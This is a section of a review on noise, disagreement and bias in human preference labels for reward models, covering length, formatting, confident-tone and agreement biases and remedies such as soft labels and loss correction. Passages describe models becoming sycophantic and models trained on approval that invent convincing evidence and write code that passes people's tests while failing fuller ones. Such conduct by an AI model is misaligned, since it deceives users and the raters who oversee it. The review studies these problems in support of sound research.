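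Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend running a small pilot, then examining each disagreement to see whether clearer instructions would resolve it. They also warn against forcing agreement. In one study they describe, researchers defined television violence so rigidly that their raters agreed well but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

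Raters may defer to the group during adjudication, so they should first review their own labels in private, as they did for *VariErr NLI*. But private review isn't enough by itself. Of 153 "neutral" labels that failed the checks in that project, 92 failed only because of the other raters' combined verdict. Those raters may have caught real errors in some cases and overruled a legitimate minority in others.

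A repeat test would probably be misleading for the ibuprofen pair, because raters who believe A's false claim would choose A again three days later. Showing them the NHS's advice could change their minds. A developer should therefore settle any factual dispute between two responses before treating a stable disagreement as a matter of taste.

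## Which shared habits of raters bias the labels?

A shared habit can also raise agreement between raters while making them less accurate. Suppose (with invented figures) that two raters each find the better response 80 percent of the time, independently, so that they agree on 68 percent of pairs. If they then stop reading closely on the same 30 percent of pairs and both pick the longer response, their overall agreement rises to about 78 percent. But if the longer response is better in only half of those pairs, each rater's accuracy falls to 71 percent. A developer who watched only the agreement rate would think the raters had improved.

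### Length and formatting

The evidence that raters favour long responses is mixed. In the 1,000 HH-RLHF pairs that de Langis and colleagues used, the chosen response averaged 142 words and the rejected one 130, a small gap given how widely the lengths varied. Bansal and colleagues found no preference for longer responses in their data. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI raters, reports that human raters chose the longer response especially often in Hindi, so the habit may differ between languages or groups of raters. Where raters do choose longer responses more often, it may be because those responses contain more of what the user needed.

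There is better evidence on formatting. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets for features that predict people's choices, without deciding beforehand what to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe how the two responses in a pair differ, using on average about four features from a list of 32. A language model then put each feature into words, for example "uses emojis". Finally, they estimated how well each feature predicts the choice:

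P(A chosen) = sigmoid(α + β × z + γ × ℓ)

Here z is the amount of the feature in A minus the amount in B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. Because the formula includes ℓ, β measures the feature's association with the choice after adjusting for length.

Movva and colleagues examined raters' preferences after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' responses and vote for one, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the predicted win rate by 48 points.

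Those effects are large, but not every rater prefers lists. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of Community Alignment's raters prefer paragraphs, and raters differed more over this feature than over any other. Raters may also choose lists partly for their content. Community Alignment's raters favoured concrete steps over advice about mindset, and steps fit naturally into a list. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not cause raters' choices, but a reward model can learn from the correlation even if they don't.

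### Telling a bias from a preference

Formatting biases a label when it changes the rater's choice without making the response better under the guidelines. Choosing a list isn't a mistake if people find lists easier to use.

Researchers can best test for a shared bias by editing a response so that only one feature changes. For example, they could pad response B, the short ibuprofen warning, with polite repetition until it was as long as response A, the false reassurance. Raters who preferred the padded version to the original would be rewarding length, while raters who preferred only a version that named the risky tablets would be rewarding information.

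*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses such edits to study vagueness. A language model rewrites a response so that it touches on many aspects of a topic without explaining any of them. A second rewrite makes the text concrete again while keeping it about as long as the vague version. Comparing the two rewrites largely rules out length as an explanation for any preference between them. It also avoids comparing a rewritten text with an untouched one, which might differ in other ways.

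When a question has a right answer, a researcher can compare raters' judgments with an expert's, but this doesn't work for matters of taste.

Researchers who have only existing data can look for matched pairs, in which the responses are equally accurate and complete but differ in length. Movva and colleagues did a statistical version of this by holding length constant. This approach is much cheaper than collecting new labels, but an unmeasured difference between the responses can still explain the result.

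### How a confident tone hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of responses and compared raters' judgments with their own. Language models summarised news articles, described Amazon products and answered how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the model to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. One group of raters scored overall quality, another marked errors, and a third judged how assertive and complex the responses were. The experiment covered 1,500 responses, and the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

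Raters reported fewer factual errors than Hosking and colleagues found, and they missed more errors in assertive responses than in cautious ones. Raters thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than responses written without an instruction on tone, but the researchers found that they contained fewer. The researchers noticed that cautious responses tended to be shorter, and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

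Complex language didn't mislead raters in the same way. Their estimates of factual errors hardly changed with complexity, although the researchers found fewer errors in the more complex responses.

The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 percent, so it changed more than tone. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main analysis, but including them didn't change the conclusions much. Second, they served as their own experts, and they acknowledge that their labels are therefore not strictly unbiased. The experiment is still good evidence that raters trust confident responses too much. The correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality is weaker evidence, because good responses may simply sound more assertive.

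Movva and colleagues found a similar preference for directness in HH-RLHF. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered a response's win rate by 14 points, and giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised it by 7. Response B might therefore lose votes for its useful question about the user's tablets. But in PRISM, where participants often discussed contentious subjects, asserting a definite opinion lowered the win rate by 8 points. People seem to want confidence in practical advice but balance on subjects like abortion or religion. Movva and colleagues didn't check whether the responses were true, so their results support the claim that raters prefer directness but don't replicate the finding that a confident tone hides errors.

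### Agreeing with the user

Researchers call a language model sycophantic when it agrees with a user it ought to correct. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a cause in raters' choices. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user. They then estimated how each feature changed the chance that raters chose a response, holding the other features constant.

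No feature changed the chance that raters would prefer a response by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. Together, the 23 features predicted 71.3 percent of the choices in pairs set aside for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model did. The features therefore capture most of what a reward model could learn from these labels.

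Sharma and colleagues also gave raters 266 misconceptions, each stated by an imaginary user who asked for a comment. Five raters compared a response that corrected the user and explained why with one that agreed persuasively. To make the test difficult, the researchers generated 4,096 agreeing responses for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Raters usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

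Those raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and they couldn't check facts online or elsewhere. The experiment therefore shows that a persuasive falsehood can fool people outside their expertise. It provides less evidence about whether people like a response because it agrees with them.

Agreeing with a user is often the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the question by separating users' valid claims from those that needed correction. An AI rater judged each claim and scored each response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit agreement). The table gives the share of comparisons in which the chosen response agreed more than the rejected one, minus the share in which it agreed less.

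| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two responses most often had equal scores for agreeableness. When the scores differed, raters preferred the more agreeable response 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 percent in Community Alignment. Some of this preference is justified, because agreeing with a valid factual claim is also accurate.

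The exception is Chatbot Arena, whose users strongly favoured responses that agreed with invalid claims about morals or relationships. They vote on answers to their own questions, so a response that takes their side in a quarrel may please them personally, whereas HH-RLHF's raters were only playing the part of a user. This explanation is plausible but untested. The figure of +23.4 could also be quite uncertain, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues include any category with more than 100 comparisons, and with only 100 the margin of error would be about 13 points either way.

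The table also depends on what the AI rater counted as valid or agreeable. The AI rater matched the majority of three researchers on 92 percent of 299 examples, and two other AI raters gave gaps in the same direction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. That is a fair reading, but there could still be a real problem on platforms where people judge advice about their own lives. The lean towards agreement grew from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes on Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

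### The order of the responses

There is only weak evidence that raters favour whichever response they read first. In Wang and colleagues' data, raters slightly favoured the second response, perhaps because of differences between the models. When de Langis and colleagues put the responses in random positions, 74 percent of the raters who went back to any part of the text looked last at the response they chose. That last look may have influenced their choice, but they may equally have been checking a decision they had already made.

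*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes a test that can separate the effect of order from that of quality in people's choices. It uses 15 pairs of responses to each instruction and the same 15 in reverse order. An undecided rater will change some answers by chance, so a changed answer alone doesn't show a bias. But that rater should choose the first position both times about as often as the second position both times, so a clear difference between those two counts would show a habit of favoring one position.

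### Wrong answers that people accept

These habits do the most harm when they lead raters to accept a wrong answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes raters accept wrong answers more often. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. For each task, the raters judged responses to 250 questions, written by the model before and after training, without knowing which version had written them.

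For reading questions, Wen and colleagues used one reward model trained on human judgements of similar answers and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

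The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points after training, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Raters put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on programs after training (558 seconds compared with 540).

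The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code that still passed the tests people wrote. In one example, the earlier and later versions of the model both wrote faulty programs. The earlier version's program passed 58.3 percent of the full set of tests but failed the first test a person wrote, while the later one's passed only 26.8 percent of the full set but passed every test people wrote for it.

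It is now doubtful that ordinary training on approval caused these increases. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to exploitation. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that Wen defends the setup as realistic, but the account is second-hand and the commenter disagrees with Wen. The other two experiments still need a corrected replication.

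This criticism applies less to the figures from before training. Even then, people accepted between 30 and 47 percent of the wrong answers, although they earned more for a correct verdict. Both versions of the model got these questions wrong, so the questions were probably harder than average. Still, raters who are trying hard and have money at stake can miss a lot of errors.

### What could help raters

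More time should help raters with difficult questions. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Raters had three minutes, so they could only search for the relevant part. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. But more time doesn't help raters who don't notice anything they need to look up.

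Fact-checking tools would probably help raters with many of the misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' experiment. About half came from a published test set and a podcast that debunks health fads, so a web search should find corrections. The experiment didn't measure this benefit, because no group had access to the tools. Raters also have to know what to check. In a pilot for the programming experiment, participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs, where a hidden error is more likely to appear. A rating screen could help by listing the factual claims on which two responses disagree, with a source to consult for each.

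Expert raters are a good choice for judging technical claims, but they don't solve the whole problem. Hosking and colleagues found errors that raters had missed, though this may be partly because they worked more slowly and carefully. Wen and colleagues' programming raters all knew Python, yet they accepted nearly a third of the wrong programs the model wrote before it was trained on human feedback. There is also no obvious reason why knowing a subject would stop raters from favoring responses with lists.

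Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the preferences of more people, but a majority vote doesn't help when most raters believe the misconception.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and showing them more varied responses, because Community Alignment had the smallest lean towards agreement of the three datasets. That is worth trying, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the comparison can't show that recruitment caused the smaller lean.

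Separate scores for accuracy and style would preserve information that an overall score mostly loses. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group to score the overall quality of 900 responses and another to mark ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source had much less effect. A reward model trained on the overall scores alone would have learned to penalize such refusals more than factual errors.

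Raters find it hard to score each quality of a response separately. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression of a response and then find faults to match it. They think precise instructions, several examples and trained raters would reduce the effect.

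A developer could also have different people give the two scores, and hide each response's style from the accuracy checker. One person would copy the factual claims from each response as plain statements, and another would check them. For response A, the checker would see only the false claim about ibuprofen, without the confident paragraphs around it. This takes two people's time on top of the ordinary rating, so it makes most sense for medical, legal and financial prompts, where a confident mistake can do the most harm.

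## How do disagreement and bias change the reward model?

Few developers can afford to have a second person check every claim in every response, so a reward model learns from a mixture of correct labels, mistakes and differences of taste. Random mistakes bring its scores closer together but don't change their order. Mistakes that most raters share can give the worse response a higher score. Where raters want different things, the score is a kind of average that may suit few of them.

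### Random errors shrink the gaps

Suppose that careful raters would prefer response B to response A with probability p, and that slips then flip a share e of the labels at random. The share of labels that favour B becomes:

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

Suppose raters prefer response B to response A with probability p, and each preference is recorded backwards with probability e. The probability that a label favors B is then q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. The first term covers preferences for B that raters recorded correctly, and the second covers preferences for A that they recorded as B. If p is 0.95 and e is 0.2, q is 0.77. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap that fits a probability q is ln[q/(1 − q)], so the flips reduce the gap from 2.94 to 1.21, though B still has the higher score. Rearranging the formula gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½), so with enough data the model still ranks the two responses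 correctly as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped.

Flipped labels shrink large reward gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. At a flip rate of 20 percent, the gap for a 60 percent preference shrinks to about 59 percent of its original size, while the gap for a 95 percent preference shrinks to 41 percent. No gap can exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, however obvious the choice is. A response that every careful rater would call dangerous may therefore score only a little lower than one that is merely clumsy. This can matter in reinforcement learning, where the gap has to outweigh the penalty for departing from the original model.

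If each label has a probability e of being flipped, a developer also needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to find out which response more people prefer in a close pair as it would without flips. That is 2.8 times as many when e is 0.2, and 25 times as many when e is 0.4.

### Shared bias changes the order

More labels don't help when raters make the same mistake. If four out of five believe the false claim about ibuprofen and choose response A, the reward model will learn to score A 1.39 above B. More labels from the same pool of raters would only make that estimate more precise.

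Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, derive a formula for this in the case of labels from an AI rater. If a model trains only on N such labels, the expected squared error in the direction of each training step is:

error = bias² + variance / N

Only the second term shrinks as N grows. The formula doesn't assume the labels come from an AI, so it also applies to people who share a false belief. Frankel and colleagues estimate the bias by comparing the cheap labels with a small set of trustworthy ones on the same examples. In a project with human raters, pairs labelled by experts could serve as the trustworthy set.

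The false belief about ibuprofen mainly affects questions about ibuprofen, whereas a taste for long responses can affect every prompt. Suppose raters' choices depend on the difference in quality plus a bonus of 0.3 for every extra 100 words (invented figures). The reward model fits their choices best by adding the same bonus to its scores. A response that is 0.5 worse but 300 words longer gains 0.9 and comes out 0.4 ahead. Testing the reward model on more labels from these raters wouldn't reveal a problem, because they would tend to choose the longer response too.

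### One score for people who want different things

In the earlier example of a grieving user, suppose 60 percent of raters slightly prefer a religious reply, A, and 40 percent strongly prefer a secular one, B. If A is worth one unit more than B to each person in the majority, and B is worth five units more than A to each person in the minority, B is better on average by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1, or 1.4 units. But an ordinary comparison records only which reply the rater prefers. The reward model therefore scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and the gap would be the same if the minority barely cared.

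Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If the developer trains on users' choices, the chatbot will mention the grant less often, which benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the few who need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of a response from comparisons alone, even with an unlimited number of them. Standard training does rank responses correctly if people's differences are just random noise that is the same for every response, but here people differ mainly over responses that mention the grant.

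They also proved that standard training ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other responses. When training has reduced the loss as far as possible, each response's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. Predicted wins rise with the reward model's score, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score. The proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared and that the model can give each response any score.

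Under this rule, the order of two responses can depend on a third. Suppose the developer adds response C, a single line of condolence. The majority ranks the responses A, B, C from best to worst, but the minority dislikes A so much that it ranks them B, C, A.

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

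B now gets the highest score, although 60 percent of raters still prefer A to B. B's score is about 0.3 higher than A's, so the reward model predicts that 58 percent of people would choose B over A. This is arguably the better outcome, because including C let the minority show how much it disliked A. But the outcome depended on which responses the developer happened to sample. Raters also have a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the majority pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 percent and A would win.

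Giving raters different instructions can have the same effect as using different raters. A reward model trained on both parts of HH-RLHF gets no information about whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs consisting of a safe response and a harmful one that a chatbot had given to a trick prompt. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52.4 percent of pairs, compared with 3.7 percent for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1 percent for one trained on both.

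### Why measured accuracy has a ceiling

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it predicts raters' choices on new pairs. A model that always picks the better response will be marked wrong whenever the rater erred. If raters are right 83 percent of the time, as OpenAI's agreement figures might imply, a perfect model would score 83 percent accuracy.

Rater disagreement limits how accurate a reward model can be. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the preferred response 72.4 percent of the time for the raters they were trained on and 69.6 percent of the time for other raters. The training raters agreed with one another only 72.6 percent of the time. The best possible reward model, which would always choose the response that more raters prefer, would match about 84 percent of individual labels if every pair of responses divided raters to the same extent. It would match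 only 72.6 percent if raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

The true ceiling lies between these two figures, so the InstructGPT reward models may have predicted their raters' choices almost as well as possible, or fallen as much as 11 points short. Collecting several labels per pair would narrow this range. The small 2.8-point drop in accuracy for raters outside the training groups is easier to interpret, since both groups probably had similar ceilings. It suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences, and possibly biases, that the raters shared.

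Wrong test labels also make changes in a model's accuracy look smaller. If a share t of the labels is wrong at random, the measured change is the true change multiplied by 1 − 2t. With a quarter of the labels wrong, a 10-point fall in accuracy looks like a 5-point fall.

### What happens when researchers add noise

Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to half of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, then trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters. With 10 percent of pairs swapped, accuracy on the unaltered test set fell by only 0.9 points. The smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61 percent even with 30 percent of pairs swapped.

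The score gaps were less robust. Wu estimates that the average gap halved when swaps reached 16 percent for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one. According to the formula for random flips, gaps should halve by 25 percent at the latest. The larger model's figure may therefore partly reflect how the model was trained, or the curve Wu fitted through only five noise levels.

Individual choices also changed, even though accuracy stayed steady. When 10 percent of the training pairs were swapped, the model's preference differed from the original model's on 11 percent of test pairs. With 30 percent swapped, it differed on 20 percent. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 percent swapped. Random errors can apparently make a reward model rely more on length, a superficial feature, presumably because length is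 easier to learn than quality when the labels are noisy.

Wu also swapped either the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps or the 30 percent with the largest. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the clear ones left it largely intact. This would be a problem for developers, because raters err most often on close pairs. The result is also surprising, because close pairs should contain the least information about what raters prefer, so reversing them should do the least harm. The finding needs replication before anyone relies on it.

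*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a clearer loss of accuracy on RewardBench. A reward model scored 84.3 percent with no added noise, 75.7 percent when half of its training labels were random, and 53.2 percent when all of them were. A random label is right about half the time, so roughly a quarter of the labels were wrong when half were random. Accuracy fell least on safety questions. Noise that shifted labels along the preference scale had little effect, with scores between 80.8 and 84.6 percent.

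### How much noise is in public datasets?

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of wrong labels in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
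| SHP | People | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags a label when a classifier that wasn't trained on that item confidently predicts a different label. They refer readers to an appendix for details, but it contains little more than a statement that they used the tool.

The two highest figures are probably far too high. The estimate for HH-RLHF covers 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so the classifier seems to have judged each response by itself. But "chosen" only means better than the other response in the pair. If both are poor, a classifier that sees only the chosen one may predict "rejected", and Cleanlab will flag a correct label. HelpSteer avoids this problem because it scores each response separately, which could explain much of the difference between the datasets.

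Agreement figures also suggest that the 39 percent estimate is too high. According to Wu, Anthropic's researchers agreed with HH-RLHF's raters 63 percent of the time. If 39 percent of the labels were wrong, even researchers who never made a mistake could have agreed with only 61 percent of them. If the researchers and raters were equally accurate, 63 percent agreement would mean that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) reports the same figure using a reward model, which disagreed with 25 percent of HH-RLHF's labels and 20 percent of those in a dataset of summaries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that 5 to 20 percent of labels are wrong in most real datasets.

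All of these methods can count a considered minority preference as an error, and they can also miss errors that most raters share. If most raters reward confident falsehoods, a classifier will learn to predict that choice and won't flag it. HelpSteer's 3.58 percent is therefore weak evidence that its labels are right.

### Soft labels

A developer with several judgements per pair can train on the division of votes instead of the majority verdict. If three out of four raters choose A, the soft label is 0.75:

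loss = −0.75 × ln sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.25 × ln sigmoid(r(B) − r(A))

This loss is lowest when A's reward is higher than B's by ln 3, about 1.1. With a majority label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, as it would if the vote had been unanimous.

Soft labels preserve disagreement, but the reward model can represent it only by making the gap between the two responses' scores smaller. A small gap could mean that the responses are almost identical, or that they are very different and people are sharply divided.

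### Models that predict a spread

To separate these cases, a reward model can predict two numbers for each response: an average score, μ, and a spread, σ, which shows how much the score varies between people or criteria. The probability of a preference is then:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which, like the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. A wide spread on either response moves the prediction towards one half.

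Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such a model on HH-RLHF and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the responses and how much from factors missing from the model's input. The responses accounted for 89 percent of the variation when the model was trained on the helpfulness labels, 77 percent on the harmlessness labels and only 53 percent on the two combined. The model had therefore picked up the conflict between the two criteria, even though the data didn't show which criterion each label was based on.

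The researchers then ranked responses by the bottom 1 percent of the predicted range instead of the average. This cut the preference for harmful responses from 30.5 to 20.3 percent but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. A variant that predicts a probability for each of several score levels cut the preference further, from 32.1 to 13.4 percent, with no loss of accuracy. When the researchers ranked responses by the average, both models did worse than the ordinary reward model, which preferred harmful responses 25.1 percent of the time. Predicting a spread therefore helped only when they used the low end of it. This caution helps avoid harmful responses, but it could also penalise information that a few people badly need and the rest find slightly annoying, such as the advice about Pell Grants.

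Comparisons can't determine how large the spreads are. If every average and every spread were ten times larger, all the predicted probabilities would stay the same. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) address this in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* by adding two coarse labels, called anchors, for each response. The labels record whether the response passes a low and a high quality threshold. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If a response has an 84 percent chance of passing the low one and a 16 percent chance of passing the high one, its average must be 0 and its spread about 1. If the chances are 69 and 31 percent, the average is still 0 but the spread is about 2.

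They trained four kinds of reward model on datasets with several judgements per pair. The table gives the accuracy of those based on a 3-billion-parameter language model. PPE-P is a benchmark of human preferences. The anchors here came from an AI rater, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Reward model | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer3, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
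| Ordinary, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Ordinary, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Average and spread | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Average and spread, with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Predicting a spread made little difference without anchors. With anchors, accuracy rose considerably on RewardBench but hardly at all on PPE-P, where the new model trained on MultiPref did slightly worse than the ordinary model with soft labels. The comparison is unfair because the anchors gave the new model information from a strong AI rater that the other models lacked. A fairer test would give the ordinary model the same information. Because the anchors come from one AI score per response, the spread may also partly measure how hard that score is to predict, not only how much people differ.

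The results favour soft labels over majority labels, though not decisively. When Fang and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of several responses, the three without anchors did about equally well. During reinforcement learning, the language model's responses soon got worse when the reward model was the one trained on majority labels or the one with an unanchored spread. Another reward model judged the responses, so this experiment doesn't show what people would have preferred.

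### Correcting the loss

If a developer knows the flip rate, it can correct for it without collecting more labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a corrected loss for direct preference optimisation, and the same algebra works for a reward model:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × L(chosen, rejected) − e × L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2e)

L(rejected, chosen) is the ordinary loss with the two labels swapped. On average over many random flips, the subtraction exactly cancels the effect of the wrong labels. In the first example, the correction would turn the observed 77 percent back into 95 percent. As e approaches one half, the denominator approaches zero, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information.

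The correction goes wrong if the disagreement is real. Suppose people split 60 to 40 and nobody makes a mistake, but the developer assumes a flip rate of 20 percent. The corrected loss raises the majority to 67 percent and widens the gap between the two responses' scores from 0.41 to 0.69. If 85 percent of people preferred one response, the correction would imply a probability of 108 percent, and training would push the scores apart without limit.

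Raters make more mistakes on some pairs of responses than on others, so it is unrealistic to assume one flip rate (the share of preferences recorded backwards) for the whole dataset. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a small neural network to estimate a separate flip probability for each pair from its content. This is more realistic, but we still can't tell from votes alone whether a 60–40 split is real disagreement or a unanimous preference that 40 percent of raters recorded wrongly.

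### Leaving labels out

Filtering removes suspicious labels instead of correcting for them. Pan and colleagues' method compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar responses, then ignores the share of labels that fit worst. They tested it on data in which they had flipped 20 percent of the labels. The table shows how much of the variation in the untouched test labels each method explained.

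| Method | HelpSteer | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.7% | 64.2% |
| Loss correction with estimated flip rates | 11.6% | 66.8% |
| A more elaborate model of the noise | 22.2% | 73.8% |
| Their filter | 30.8% | 77.2% |

These are substantial gains, but the researchers knew that a fifth of the labels were wrong, and they used good-or-bad labels for single responses instead of preference pairs. With real data, the filter uses Cleanlab to estimate how many labels to ignore. On HH-RLHF, it would ignore 39 percent of the labels based on a very doubtful estimate.

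A rough calculation suggests why Stiennon and colleagues gained nothing by leaving out their least reliable raters. On close pairs, adding a small group of worse raters helps as long as their value of 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate, is more than half that of the others. If most raters err 10 percent of the time, a few who err less than 30 percent of the time are still worth keeping. OpenAI had already dismissed some raters, and those who remained may well have met this condition.

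Another option is to reverse disputed labels. *RLTHF* reversed the quarter of HH-RLHF labels that contradicted its model's predictions, and direct preference optimisation then gave better results than it did with the original labels. The reversals probably corrected more mistakes than they introduced. But reversing or removing every label that contradicts a model's predictions also discards minority judgements, including correct ones like the pharmacist's in the ibuprofen example.

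Extra votes on important pairs are the safest remedy for random errors. A corrected loss is also reasonable if the developer has measured the flip rate through repeated judgements. Soft labels suit disagreements that persist after raters have seen the evidence. None of these remedies corrects a mistake that most raters share. To correct one, the developer needs better-informed raters or a set of expert labels to check the existing labels against.

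### How optimisation enlarges errors

Errors in a reward model do more harm when a developer selects responses for high scores. Suppose each response's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1. The average error of a randomly chosen response is zero. If the developer generates four responses and keeps the one with the highest score, its average error is about 0.7. With 64 responses, it is about 1.7. Selection favours both good responses and ones the reward model overrates, so the more responses the developer generates, the more the winner's score overstates its quality on average.

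True quality also rises in this example, but it doesn't have to. For 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 responses each and let reward models trained on swapped labels choose among them. The reward model trained on the original labels judged the results. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the choices improved on random ones, and at 50 percent there was no improvement. Yet every reward model gave its own choices higher scores as the number of responses grew. A developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress. (The judge had itself learned from HH-RLHF's raters, so the experiment can't detect any harm from biases they shared.)

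Reinforcement learning can amplify the reward model's errors, because the language model changes its responses to get higher scores. In the earlier example, raters added a bonus of 0.3 for every 100 words. A chatbot can improve its answer to a question about ibuprofen only so much, but it can always make the answer longer. Even if the bias decided only a few close comparisons between responses of ordinary length, adding words could become the easiest way to raise the score.

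Optimisation also exaggerates a majority preference. Let β be the weight of the penalty described earlier, and let the gap be the difference in reward between two responses. A language model that maximises the full reward multiplies its original odds of giving the first response instead of the second by e^(gap/β). Suppose it was equally likely to give the grieving user the religious response or the secular one, and raters split 60 to 40 in favour of the religious one, which makes the gap 0.41. If β is 1, the model will give the religious response 60 percent of the time, which matches the raters. If β is 0.1, it will do so about 98 percent of the time, so people who strongly wanted the secular response will almost never get it.

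A larger penalty limits all of these effects, but it also limits what the language model can learn from correct labels. A developer can find the right balance by having people compare responses from several stages of training, including fact-checkers for claims that ordinary raters tend to get wrong. Rising reward scores can't show whether the balance is right.

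## How much of the work can AI raters take over?

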